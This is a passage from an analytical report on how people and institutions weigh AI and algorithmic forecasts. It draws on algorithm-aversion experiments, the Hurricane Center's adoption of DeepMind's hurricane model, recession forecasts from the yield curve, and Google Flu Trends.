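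For each percentage point between their own expectation and the 5% forecast, investors moved about 0.52 points towards the forecast when it came from analysts, 0.50 when it came from the AI model and 0.47 when it came from analysts using AI. Only the difference between 0.52 and 0.47 was statistically significant, and for an investor who had expected 10%, it amounts to less than 0.3 percentage points. Investors also rated the AI model's forecast about a quarter of a point less credible than the analysts' on a seven-point scale. The algorithm seems to lose its advantage when the alternative is an expert, but the resulting penalty is small.

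People may find a forecast more persuasive when it uses a familiar method, even if another method is more accurate. In a follow-up with 600 people, investors moved further towards an AI forecast when it was described as using ordinary least squares, a basic statistical method for fitting a line to data. Describing the AI as a deep neural network had no such effect, although neural networks have generally predicted returns better.

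The experiment can't show whether discounting the AI was a mistake. The S&P 500 rose about 16% over the following year. More than half the investors had initially expected more than 5%, so following the forecast, whoever made it, moved them further from the actual figure.

The participants most like a ministry's staff were volunteers in an eight-month geopolitical forecasting tournament for IARPA. In *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020) compared forecasters who could see a statistical model's predictions with others who couldn't, on questions about quantities such as exchange rates and share indices. They estimated that forecasters gave the model an average weight of only 14%. At that weight, the ministry's staff would raise their forecast from 5% to 8.5% and still not move the families.

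Forecasters relied more on the model when it confirmed what they already believed. The weight they gave it rose from about 7% to 15% among the less skilled half, and from about 15% to 20% among the more skilled half. Agreement is a poor reason to rely on a model, because a forecast that matches your own adds little. The more skilled forecasters were also better at recognising which questions the model would do well on.

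But a weight of 14% was not clearly too low. The models and the people were about equally accurate, and simulations by Abeliuk and colleagues suggested that more trust would have helped on questions where the model was good and hurt where it was poor. On one question about the South Korean currency, forecasters without the model gradually moved towards the right answer, while those who could see it stayed closer to its incorrect forecast. So people can give a model little weight on average and still be misled by it on some questions. The method also can't distinguish distrust of the model from confidence in one's own view, since both lead to a low weight.

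### Following bad advice

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice, in a national security setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, and gave them advice from either a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias was most common among people who knew a little about AI, and levelled off among those who knew the most.

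Horowitz and Kahn compared different people, so their result doesn't show that a short course on AI would make officials too trusting. The participants were also members of the public, and their task was identification rather than forecasting. The result is still a reason to test whether people can reject bad advice after such a course.

Prediction tasks provide more direct evidence. Irlenbusch's *Human Trust in AI* (2026) surveys experiments published since 2020. In one, Chevrier and colleagues gave people poor advice. Participants were more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a person, and they earned less as a result. In another, Klingbeil and colleagues found that people relied too much on AI advice even when it contradicted other information they had.

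Some people may follow a machine because it protects them from blame. In an experiment by Feier and colleagues that Irlenbusch describes, people could delegate a task that affected others' money. When the result was bad, others punished them less if they had delegated to a machine, but delegating to a person gave no comparable protection. If inquiries treat ministers the same way, they could be more lenient with one who did nothing before a war because a model had given war a low probability.

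AI forecasters can also give reasons for their forecasts, unlike the simple models in most of these experiments. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, gave 991 people six forecasting questions and a language model to consult. The researchers instructed one group's assistant to reason like a superforecaster and another's to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had a weaker model that gave no probabilities. People with either of the stronger assistants were about a quarter more accurate than the control group.

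Reassuringly, a deliberately bad forecaster didn't make people worse at forecasting. Participants may have ignored its probabilities, or it may have also supplied useful facts. Excluding one unusual question, the improvement was 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the bad one, but the researchers made that comparison only after seeing the results. Each participant used only one assistant, so the experiment didn't test whether people could tell which of two assistants to trust.

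### Action, control and time pressure

People are more willing to approve of AI advice than to act on it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis in which people generally preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but showed no significant preference when they only had to evaluate it. The preference for humans was also weaker when the decision felt remote from the person making it.

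Antoniou's own experiment fits this pattern. Participants judged whether answers to economic questions were correct, and they didn't favour those from human economists over those from chatbots. A ministry's staff may therefore show more trust in the model when they rate its reports than when they have to order an evacuation.

Some apparent distrust of machines is reluctance to hand over a decision to anyone. Irlenbusch cites work by Ivanova-Stenzel showing that people underused both human and AI agents, even when those agents were demonstrably better than they were. Explaining the model to such people may not help, because their objection isn't to the model. Allen and Choudhury found another reason for caution among experienced workers, who were more averse to algorithms because they felt more accountable for what might go wrong.

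Time pressure has the opposite effect. Jung and Seiter, also in Irlenbusch's survey, found that people in a hurry were less confident in their own forecasts and more willing to rely on an algorithm. This could be dangerous in a crisis, when officials would have less time to check the model and its record from ordinary periods would be least informative.

### Remedies and their size

Letting people adjust a model's forecasts makes them more willing to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, gave people a choice between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm when they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. This held even when the experimenters severely restricted the changes.

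Letting people adjust a model's forecasts may make those forecasts less accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that a model misses by 20 points on average, people miss by 30, and their adjustments raise the model's error to 22. If the right to adjust raises the share of people who use the model from 30% to 70%, the average error falls from 27 to 24.4. But in an office where everyone already uses the model, the same right would raise the error from 20 to 22. Ministries that ignore their models would benefit from allowing small adjustments, while those that already follow a good model could end up with less accurate forecasts.

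Most remedies for people's reluctance to use algorithms have modest effects. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 89 results from 32 experiments and found an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. If willingness to use an algorithm follows a bell curve, the average person who received a remedy would be more willing than about 59% of those who didn't, compared with 50% if the remedy had no effect. Changing the setting in which people encountered the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55 standard deviations, which would raise the 59% to about 71%. Capogrosso and colleagues suggest telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, or describing the task in more objective terms.

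Those two measures would also make people more willing to use a bad algorithm. A ministry that wants its staff to rely on the model only when that is warranted should tell them how accurate the model and their own forecasts are. Harvey and De Baets found that showing people the accuracy of both kinds of forecast could remove the effect of feedback on their choices. Dargnies and colleagues, as reported in Irlenbusch's survey, found that managers delegated more hiring decisions to an algorithm after feedback on their own errors. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf found that information about performance increased reliance on AI but rarely eliminated people's desire for control.

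This result differs from that of the 2015 experiments, in which people watched the model forecast better and still rejected it. Those people saw the results one student at a time, and each miss reminded them that the model was imperfect. To compare the forecasters, they had to keep track of the size of 30 errors. With a summary that gives each forecaster's average error, people don't have to do this.

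Explanations have been less successful. Dargnies and colleagues found that telling people how the hiring algorithm weighted applicants' characteristics didn't make them more willing to accept it. Schmidt and colleagues showed people which words a program had used to classify film reviews and how confident it was, which could reduce trust when the program's reasoning looked strange to them. Irlenbusch concludes that information should help people distinguish reliable advice from unreliable advice, and that an increase in trust is not in itself a success. By that standard, an explanation that exposes a model's bad reasoning has worked even if fewer people then use the model.

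### From the laboratory to the ministry

Participants in these experiments had little at stake, typically a dollar or two or a place in a raffle. Irlenbusch reports work by Greiner and colleagues in which people relied more on algorithmic advice when their pay depended on performance than when it was fixed. But nobody knows how to extrapolate from stakes of a few dollars to decisions about the safety of an embassy. Most participants were also members of the public or students who decided alone, whereas an official has colleagues, a reputation and superiors who may have already taken a position.

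The machines have changed as well. The model that people rejected in 2015 made predictions that had a correlation of only 0.53 with the business students' results. The investors in 2024 read two sentences attributed to an unnamed AI system. None of these experiments gave officials an AI forecaster that had a long public record comparable to a superforecaster's and presented its sources and arguments. People might trust such a system more than the older models because of its record, and they might also trust it more than they should because it writes well.

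Rare events are especially hard to study this way. If each of the 15 practice forecasts had been about a country with a 2% chance of war, about three in four participants would have seen no war. Those participants might have seen the model raise false alarms, but never a correct warning. Researchers could instead show people hundreds of simulated country-years, but the participants would know that no real people were in danger.

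## Field records of working forecasters who can overrule a model

Many professional forecasters can overrule a model when money or lives are at stake. Some have left long records of what the model forecast, what the person did with it and what happened.

### Sales forecasts

Companies that make or sell goods often use software to forecast demand for each product from its past sales. A planner then reviews the forecast and can change or reject it before the company uses it. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In three of them, the planners' changes made the forecasts more accurate on average.

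Large changes to the model's forecast tended to help the most, while small ones often did harm. Increases were much less likely to help than cuts, and more often moved the forecast in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues took this as a sign of a general bias towards optimism.

The size of a change probably matters because a planner who makes a large one usually has a specific reason for it, such as a promotion the software doesn't know about. Small changes are more likely to be reactions to noise. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 1,000 units and the company sells 1,005. Changing the forecast by 20 units makes it worse in either direction. If a promotion raises sales to 1,100, any increase of less than 200 units improves the forecast, so a planner who knows about the promotion can badly overestimate its effect and still help.

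The planners regularly learned how much each product had sold, but many stayed too optimistic. Feedback may not be enough to correct this when a planner has another reason to forecast high, such as pleasing a sales manager.

### Admissions scores

Planners change forecasts very often, but some experts hardly seem to respond to a model's number. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw each application with a score from 1 to 10, based on a model's estimate of the applicant's chance of admission. The researchers built two models that were about equally accurate but used different years of past data, and randomly chose which model's score the officers saw. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants.

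When the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score instead of the lower one raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Which score they saw apparently mattered little to the officers, but the experiment doesn't rule out an effect large enough to matter to applicants. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 1.1. Only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so a rise of 1.1 points would increase an applicant's chances by more than a quarter.

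The experiment also varied only which score the officers saw, so it couldn't show whether having any score changed their decisions, for instance by leading them to read some applications earlier. Ignoring the score wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the models used past decisions to predict what the university's own officers would decide and had no access to recommendation letters.

Scores do influence experts in some other settings. Lee and colleagues cite Stevenson and Doleac's study of judges in Virginia, in which higher risk scores led to longer sentences. The judges were still lenient towards young defendants with high scores, and they used the scores less over time. In a study of a child-welfare hotline by De-Arteaga and colleagues, staff were less likely to follow a score when the one displayed was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The staff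 seem to have had information that helped them recognise bad scores.

### How the Hurricane Center makes a forecast

The fullest public record of experts working with an AI model comes from the US National Hurricane Center, part of the National Weather Service. Every six hours during a storm, it forecasts the storm's position and maximum wind speed at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead.

The forecasters have three hours to prepare each forecast, and the large physics-based models, which solve equations for the movement of the atmosphere on supercomputers, aren't ready in time. For example, when a forecast starts from conditions at noon and goes out at 3 p.m., the noon run of the main American model, the GFS, isn't ready until about 4 p.m. (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *Forecast Verification Report*). So the forecasters use the GFS run from 6 a.m. and shift its predicted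 track to pass through the storm's actual position at noon.

Forecasters also use consensus forecasts, which combine several models. The simplest average the models' predictions. Another, called HCCA, weights each model by its past performance and tries to correct its usual errors. From 2023 to 2025, the best consensus forecasts were about as accurate as the official Atlantic track forecasts, and both were more accurate than any single model with a record covering all three years. Human forecasters weigh all this guidance and decide on the official forecast.

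In June 2025 Google DeepMind introduced an AI hurricane model developed with the Center. The company trained it on decades of global weather data and records of past storms. The model starts from a European weather centre's estimate of the current atmosphere and applies the patterns it has learned, without solving the physical equations. It is fast enough to produce many slightly different forecasts, called an ensemble, and the Center scores their average. The 2025 season was the first in which the Center used AI models in live forecasting.

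### The 2025 scores

The Center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025. The table shows average errors for the official forecast and for DeepMind's. Track errors are in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each), and wind speed errors are in knots.

| Hours ahead | Official track error | DeepMind track error | Official wind error | DeepMind wind error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
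| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| 36 | 41.9 | 34.8 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 13.1 | 12.3 |
| 60 | 62.2 | 50.8 | 14.1 | 13.5 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 17.2 | 17.3 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 20.4 | 21.9 |

Cangialosi and colleagues compared the models only when all of them were available. That left 193 track forecasts at 12 hours ahead and 59 at 120 hours ahead. It also excluded the first two storms of the season, which occurred before DeepMind's forecasts were available.

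They wrote that DeepMind "slightly outperformed" the Center on track from 12 to 72 hours. At 12 hours its average error was only 4% smaller, but from 24 to 72 hours it was 15 to 18% smaller, which is more than slight. The difference looks smaller on the Center's charts because they show skill, the percentage by which a forecast reduces the error of a simple baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

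The baseline uses only the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms. At 48 hours it missed by 191 nautical miles. Measured against that error, the official forecast had a skill of 74% and DeepMind had 78%.

The practical difference was modest for someone preparing for a storm. At 72 hours, DeepMind was closer by about 15 nautical miles on average. The Center shows the uncertainty in its three-day Atlantic forecasts with a circle drawn to contain two-thirds of recent errors, and for 2026 that circle has a radius of 95 nautical miles.

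Early press reports were right about track. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepMind had beaten the official forecast for the first 72 hours of Hurricane Erin, and the season's averages showed the same pattern. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025), by the meteorologist Michael Lowry, reported preliminary figures from James Franklin, a retired branch chief at the Center. In those figures, DeepMind beat the official track forecast and beat every other model on both track and intensity.

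The claims about DeepMind's intensity forecasts were too strong. Lowry wrote in Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) that DeepMind had beaten the official intensity forecast across most forecast periods. In the Center's Atlantic figures, DeepMind beat it at three of the eight periods and tied at one. In the eastern Pacific, both the official forecast and HCCA were more accurate than DeepMind at all eight.

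*The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) reported that forecasters thought DeepMind's model had helped them reach the "holy grail" of predicting rapid changes in intensity. But the official Atlantic intensity errors in 2025 were 16 to 50% larger than the average of the previous five years, mainly because many storms strengthened unusually fast. DeepMind's model was the best at predicting rapid strengthening two to three days ahead, according to Local 10, but did poorly at shorter range.

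Google DeepMind (2026) says its three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, and the Atlantic track figures support this. DeepMind's three-day error was 66.5 nautical miles, close to the two-day error of the leading European physics-based model (65.2) and smaller than that of the GFS (78.9). The gain over the Center's official forecast was smaller, about nine hours, because the official error reached 66.5 nautical miles at roughly 63 hours.

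A single season also contains few storms, and forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to have similar errors. In the Atlantic, DeepMind's advantage had nearly disappeared by 96 hours. In the eastern Pacific, it was negligible up to 24 hours but reached 27% at 96 hours and 22% at 120. Because these patterns are opposite, they don't show much about how far ahead the model forecasts best. The evidence that its track forecasts were better overall is much stronger.

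### Hurricane Melissa

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025 as a Category 5 storm. Its sustained winds reached 185 miles an hour, and it killed dozens of people across the Caribbean (WUSF, 2025). Days earlier, the models had disagreed about its path. The GFS kept predicting a turn out to sea that never happened, and its five-day forecasts of the storm's position were off by an average of about 500 miles. The AI models identified the likely track and intensity very early.

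The forecasters sided with the AI models. Local 10 reports that DeepMind's model gave them the confidence to issue "uncharacteristically aggressive forecasts" well before landfall. WUSF noted that the Center also cited the model in many of the written discussions that explain its forecasts, particularly for Melissa. To overrule one model using another, the forecasters had to judge which deserved more trust that week.

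Nobody can know what the forecasters would have predicted without DeepMind. Those who credit it include Google, which built it, and Lowry, who has championed it since its first season. Lowry points out that official errors usually rise when the GFS has a bad year, but in 2025 the official Atlantic track errors were below their five-year average even though the GFS had its worst season in about 20 years. DeepMind is a plausible explanation, but the forecasters had other reasons to discount the GFS. Its average five-day Atlantic error for the season was 362 nautical miles, compared with 175 for the European physics-based model and 180 for the Canadian one.

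### The Center's advice to the public

Wallace Hogsett, who led the National Hurricane Center's adoption of AI models, asked everyone to "focus on the NHC forecast" in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026). He said the official forecast was "the most skillful and consistent, surpassing any individual model forecast".

The Center's own figures for track in 2025 contradict the claim about skill. They support it only for models with a longer record, which excludes DeepMind's. Hogsett had a good reason to rely on several seasons, since one season can be misleading and new models take a long time to evaluate. But someone who wanted the most accurate Atlantic track forecast for the next three days would have done better with DeepMind's in 2025.

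The official forecasters in that comparison could see DeepMind's output for much of the season and used it. They would probably have done worse without it, so the table may understate the model's lead over forecasters working without AI. The table also suggests that the official forecasters gave the model too little weight, as people usually did in advice experiments. Giving it little weight was sensible early in the season, because the model had almost no live record.

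Consistency is a better reason for preferring the official forecast. Lowry (2026) explains in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency, because a forecast that swings back and forth every six hours is hard to use when planning an evacuation. Suppose the official forecast moves halfway towards each new model run. If the model correctly shifts its predicted landfall 60 miles east and keeps it there, the official landfall will be 30 miles east of its original position after one run, 45 after two and 52.5 after three, so it will be less accurate than the model while it catches up. If the model instead jumps back on the next run, the official landfall moves 30 miles east and then returns to 15, and a town 60 miles east avoids a needless alarm.

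From 2023 to 2025, the official forecast changed less from one run to the next than the leading models and consensus forecasts did, but Cangialosi and colleagues did not include DeepMind in that comparison. A computer could also smooth DeepMind's forecasts by the same halfway rule, and the Center could then test whether its own forecasts still did better than the smoothed ones.

Hogsett argues for using several models because physics-based and AI models make different kinds of errors, so their disagreements help forecasters judge the range of possible outcomes. That is a reason to consult the weaker models, but it doesn't mean that blending them with the best one will always improve the forecast. In 2025 the official track forecast drew on many models and still had larger errors than DeepMind's model alone at most lead times.

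The Center is also responsible for the watches and warnings that tell people when to act. Besides predicting a storm's track, it forecasts storm surge and explains the risk to local officials. These duties are a strong argument for having one official source, even if its track forecast isn't always the most accurate. People who chose their own model might have picked the GFS and concluded that Melissa would miss Jamaica. The Center's advice was therefore good for most of the public, although its claim to be more accurate than any single model was out of date.

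### The 2026 season

DeepMind did at least as well in 2026. Lowry reported Franklin's preliminary figures for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. DeepMind's track errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's at five days. The two were about equally accurate on intensity, and HCCA was better than both.

DeepMind's lead at five days may not have grown much since 2025. Pacific storms probably dominated the 2026 averages, and DeepMind was already 22% better there at five days in 2025. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists ten named storms and only one hurricane in the Atlantic, while Commander's *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (2026) lists 20 named storms and ten hurricanes in the eastern Pacific.

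Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September, shows why the Center might accept a larger error. DeepMind's track errors for the storm were much smaller than the official forecast's, but at first its predictions jumped around far more. The gap in accuracy may come from forecasters keeping the official forecast consistent, or from their still giving the model too little weight. The published averages don't show which explanation is right.

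The Atlantic's only hurricane, Isaias, struck near Destin, Florida, on 9 October. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that conventional models initially forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model also predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, according to Lowry (2026) in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*. The European and American physics-based models predicted landfall at least a day too late, which could have misled people about how long they had to leave.

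The analysis of Isaias came from HurriLab, a weather technology company that Hogsett founded in June after leaving the Center. As of mid-October, DeepMind was still more accurate than the official track forecast in both oceans, according to Franklin's preliminary figures. The Center published its verification of 2025 at the end of March 2026, so final figures for 2026 are probably some months away.

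The model has also changed. Its ensemble had at most 50 forecasts in 2025 and could have 1,000 in 2026. An older version's record is good but imperfect evidence about a new version, and even weaker evidence about another organisation's AI. The European weather centre's AI model, for example, predicted tracks very well in 2025 but showed no skill on intensity, because its coarse training data made its forecast hurricanes weaken too quickly.

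### What forecasters want from AI guidance

Before DeepMind's hurricane model arrived, Cains, Wirz and colleagues interviewed 16 other National Weather Service forecasters about what would make them trust AI (*Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, 2024). In interviews of about an hour and a half, each forecaster examined one of two experimental AI products, one that predicted severe hail and one that predicted storm type. They rated the product's trustworthiness from 0 to 10, then rated it again after reading details about it.

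Evidence of how well the product's past forecasts had done raised trust for 14 of the 16 forecasters. Information about the AI technique raised it for 13, information about the training data for 11, and information about the developers also for 11. All nine who could explore the storm-type product's forecasts on an interactive map trusted the product more afterward.

Even so, most of them wanted to use a product before relying on it. One raised his rating from 2 to 8 but said he would need personal experience to trust it further. Experienced forecasters learn which models do well in which kinds of weather, and a table of average scores can't replace that knowledge. Some said they would initially want to know how a model worked, but would care less once they trusted it.

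Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024), in *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters’ Perceptions of AI/ML*, combined these interviews with 13 others about coastal fog. None of the 29 forecasters opposed using AI. Twelve had reviewed a product before learning that it was AI. None of them said that learning this made them think worse of it, and some became more enthusiastic.

These results look very different from the laboratory findings of algorithm aversion, but forecasters who disliked AI may have declined to take part or kept their objections to themselves. Neither study observed what the forecasters did during a real storm. Weather forecasters had also worked with computer models throughout their careers, so an AI model was one more tool.

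Several forecasters doubted that AI could predict rare extremes, because it would have few examples to learn from. Melissa is evidence against that doubt, though it is only one storm. Some worried that AI forecasts would jump around from run to run, as DeepMind's later did for Lowell. Many also feared losing their jobs, but said that the service's duty to protect life and property mattered more.

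### False alarms and tornado deaths

Forecasters who smooth out a model's jumps are partly trying to avoid false alarms. The best-known evidence that false alarms lead to deaths comes from tornadoes, for which about three in four American warnings are false. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter found that US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people, other things being equal, in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share, roughly a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29%.

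For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that the share of false alarms in a county didn't predict whether its residents said they took shelter. People had little idea what the share was, and thought warnings were more accurate than they are. But in an earlier survey, *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves.

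Deaths are a better measure of harm than survey answers, but they don't show whether anyone ignored a warning. Areas where tornadoes are hard to detect could have both more false alarms and more deaths for reasons that Simmons and Sutter's statistical controls missed. The surveys depend on people reporting their own behaviour accurately. False alarms probably do some harm, but how much is uncertain.

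Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms raise tornado casualties by about as much as warning time lowers them. If they are right, warning more often would bring no clear benefit, because forecasters would catch more tornadoes but also raise more false alarms. A more accurate model could reduce false alarms without missing more tornadoes, which gives forecasters a strong reason to adopt one.

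### Why DeepMind gained authority so quickly

Meszaros notes that new hurricane models usually take years of refinement after their introduction. DeepMind's model appeared in June 2025, and by October the Center's forecasters were citing it to explain forecasts on which lives depended. They had given the model epistemic authority by coming to believe it, but kept decision authority for themselves.

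Rapid feedback made this possible. During a storm, forecasters can compare a new 12-hour forecast with the outcome several times a day. By the end of a season they have hundreds of scored forecasts, which is a substantial record even though forecasts for the same storm aren't independent.

The Center also publishes its errors every year, next to those of the models. A 1993 law on government performance commits it to a public target for its two-day Atlantic track forecasts. The 2025 target was an average error of 52 nautical miles, and the Center missed it by 1.4 nautical miles. An agency that the public judges by its accuracy has a good reason to adopt a model that reduces its errors. College admissions officers have no comparable score, and a sales planner may want to please colleagues with a high forecast.

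The Center tested the model with its developers before using it for operational decisions, and forecasters then worked with it during the season. This gave them the track record and personal experience that the interviewed forecasters had wanted.

The forecasters also gave up little authority by adopting the model, because it became one more input to a forecast they still issued. They could follow it closely for Melissa and more cautiously for Lowell, and the public continued to hear from one official source. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were also more willing to use an algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts.

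These conditions were all present at once, so the case doesn't show which mattered most. A foreign ministry could copy the trial period, publish scores and keep one official forecast that includes the model's. But only a few new wars start each year, so its staff would have to decide how much to trust the model long before they had a record like the Hurricane Center's.

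## Case histories of machine warnings ignored, heeded and over-trusted

Most institutions that receive a machine warning know much less about the machine than the Hurricane Center knew about DeepMind's model. Some have left good records of what they did, but historians tend to choose cases by how they ended. The imaginary ministry's model raised 65 alarms, 16 of them before wars. If officials had ignored them all, historians would write about the 16 wars and forget the 49 false alarms, and readers would think the model was nearly always right. Warnings that people heeded in time are also easy to forget, because no disaster followed.

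Clear cases of officials ignoring a proven model just before a disaster are rare, partly because few models have been tested on disasters. The closest example is probably the yield curve before the recession of 2007 to 2009.

### The yield curve in 2006

Investors normally want a higher interest rate for lending to the US government for ten years than for three months. The gap between the two rates, called the yield spread, shrinks when the Federal Reserve raises short-term rates. It can turn negative if investors also expect a weak economy to bring rates down later, and economists then say that the yield curve has inverted. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York uses the spread to estimate the chance that the economy will be in recession a year later:

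chance of recession = N(−0.533 − 0.633 × spread)

N turns the number in brackets into a probability, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below that number. A spread of 2 percentage points gives a probability of about 4%, a spread of zero gives about 30%, and a spread of −1 gives about 54%.

Rudebusch and Williams (2008), in *Forecasting Recessions*, compared a similar model with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has asked a few dozen economists every quarter since 1968 for the probability that the economy will shrink. To keep the comparison fair, Rudebusch and Williams refitted the model each quarter using only the data available at the time. The economists did slightly better on the current quarter, though chance could explain the difference. Three and four quarters ahead, the model was significantly more accurate. For year-ahead forecasts since 1988, the best weighted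 average of the two put zero weight on the economists' forecasts.

The economists could easily have used the model, since researchers had publicised the yield curve's record by the late 1980s. Rudebusch and Williams note that over the next 20 years forecasters often acknowledged this record but argued that special circumstances made the latest signal misleading.

Much of the model's advantage after 1987, however, came from long expansions, when it correctly indicated that a recession was unlikely. During those years the economists kept giving about a 20% chance that the economy would be shrinking a year later, which was too high. The model also did better in the quarters when the economy did shrink, but the United States had only two recessions between 1988 and early 2007, so its record of predicting them is thin. The model kept its advantage when *The Continuing Power of the Yield Spread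 in Forecasting Recessions* (Croushore and Marsten, 2014) added the 2007–09 recession. FORRT's *Forecasting Recessions*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a second successful replication from 2024.

In March 2006 the ten-year rate was barely above short-term rates. The New York formula gives about a 30% chance of recession for a spread that small, compared with about 1% two years earlier. In *Reflections on the Yield Curve and Monetary Policy*, a speech he gave as the new chairman of the Federal Reserve, Bernanke (2006) said he did not think the flat curve pointed to a significant slowdown. He argued that interest rates had been high when earlier inversions led to recessions, but were now low by historical standards. He added that other useful indicators, such as the extra interest companies pay to borrow, were consistent with solid growth.

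Bernanke's most technical argument was about the term premium, the extra return that investors want for the risk of holding long-term bonds. If the premium shrinks, long-term rates fall and the curve flattens even if nobody expects a recession. Cheaper long-term borrowing should then help the economy. He listed several possible reasons for a smaller premium, including steadier inflation, bond purchases by Asian central banks and new rules for pension funds.

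Bernanke was in effect claiming to have seen several "broken legs", facts that justify overruling a formula. His reasons were plausible, and he had published research supporting the one about the level of interest rates, but all were open to dispute. He also gave no probability, so it is hard to tell how far he was overruling the model. Someone who fully accepted a 30% chance of recession could also have said that a recession was unlikely.

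The Federal Reserve raised rates three more times, to 5.25% in June 2006. The curve inverted that summer, and the formula's estimate rose to about 40%. The recession began in December 2007, 21 months after the speech, and unemployment eventually reached 10%. Bernanke was right about the following year, which is as far ahead as the formula forecasts, but his reasons for calm looked much worse by 2008. The healthy indicators had been particularly misleading, because companies can borrow cheaply late in a credit boom, when lenders have stopped worrying.

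If the Federal Reserve had believed the model, it might have cut rates sooner than September 2007. But a forecast of a 40% chance of recession would not have identified bad mortgages or the banks that held them, so the Fed could have heeded it and still failed to prevent the financial crisis.

### The inversion of 2022 to 2024

The yield curve inverted again in the autumn of 2022 and stayed inverted for about two years. By May 2023 the New York formula gave about a 70% chance of recession a year later, far higher than before the 2007 recession. The signal's record also looked better by then, because the curve had inverted before every American recession since the late 1960s. However, one of those successes was luck, because a pandemic caused the 2020 recession that followed the 2019 inversion.

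Many economists agreed with the model's forecast this time. In October 2022 those surveyed by the Wall Street Journal put the chance of a recession within a year at 63% on average. The Federal Reserve kept raising rates anyway, to above 5%, because inflation had passed 9% that summer. One of the best-known sceptics was Campbell Harvey, who had documented the yield curve's forecasting power in the 1980s. He argued in early 2023 that the curve might be giving a false signal. One of his reasons was that the signal had become famous enough to change behaviour. If he was right, the forecast helped to prevent the recession by prompting companies and households to cut back early and avoid a worse slump later.

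The expected recession didn't come, and the economy grew by nearly 3% in both 2023 and 2024. Output dipped in the first quarter of 2025, when importers stocked up before new tariffs. Rudebusch and Williams define any quarter of falling output as a recession, so by their definition the forecast would count as a success, but the dip was hardly the slump people had expected.

The formula gave about 40% before the worst recession in decades and about 70% before a year in which no recession came. Its average Brier score on those two forecasts is 0.425, worse than the 0.34 that a constant forecast of 20% would have scored. The formula would overtake the constant forecast after five years without a recession in which it gave 3%. An official who remembers only the dramatic episodes could easily conclude that the formula is useless, even though scoring every year would show that it is fairly good.

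Bernanke in 2006 and Harvey in 2023 both gave plausible reasons for discounting the yield curve. Harvey's scepticism turned out to be right and Bernanke's at best premature, but it would have been hard to tell in advance whose argument would hold up.

### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which published estimates of how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published this figure, but took a week or two to collect reports. Flu Trends estimated current illness with a lag of only about a day, so it was predicting a figure that the CDC had yet to publish.

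To build Flu Trends, Google's engineers compared about 50 million common search terms with past CDC data and kept the 45 that matched best. The estimates had a correlation of about 0.97 with the CDC's figures on data the engineers had held back. Researchers and journalists began to cite Flu Trends as a model of what could be done with large amounts of data.

Google Flu Trends missed the start of the swine flu pandemic in the spring of 2009, and Google revised it that year. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) describes how the revised system estimated more than double the CDC's figure for the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness in the winter of 2012–13. Its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011.

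Lazer and colleagues blame "big data hubris", the assumption that a huge quantity of data can replace careful measurement. Google had 50 million search terms to match against only 1,152 CDC data points. If one in 100,000 terms matched by coincidence, that would be 500 useless terms, far more than the 45 Google needed. The engineers had to remove searches about high-school basketball, which is popular in the same months as flu.

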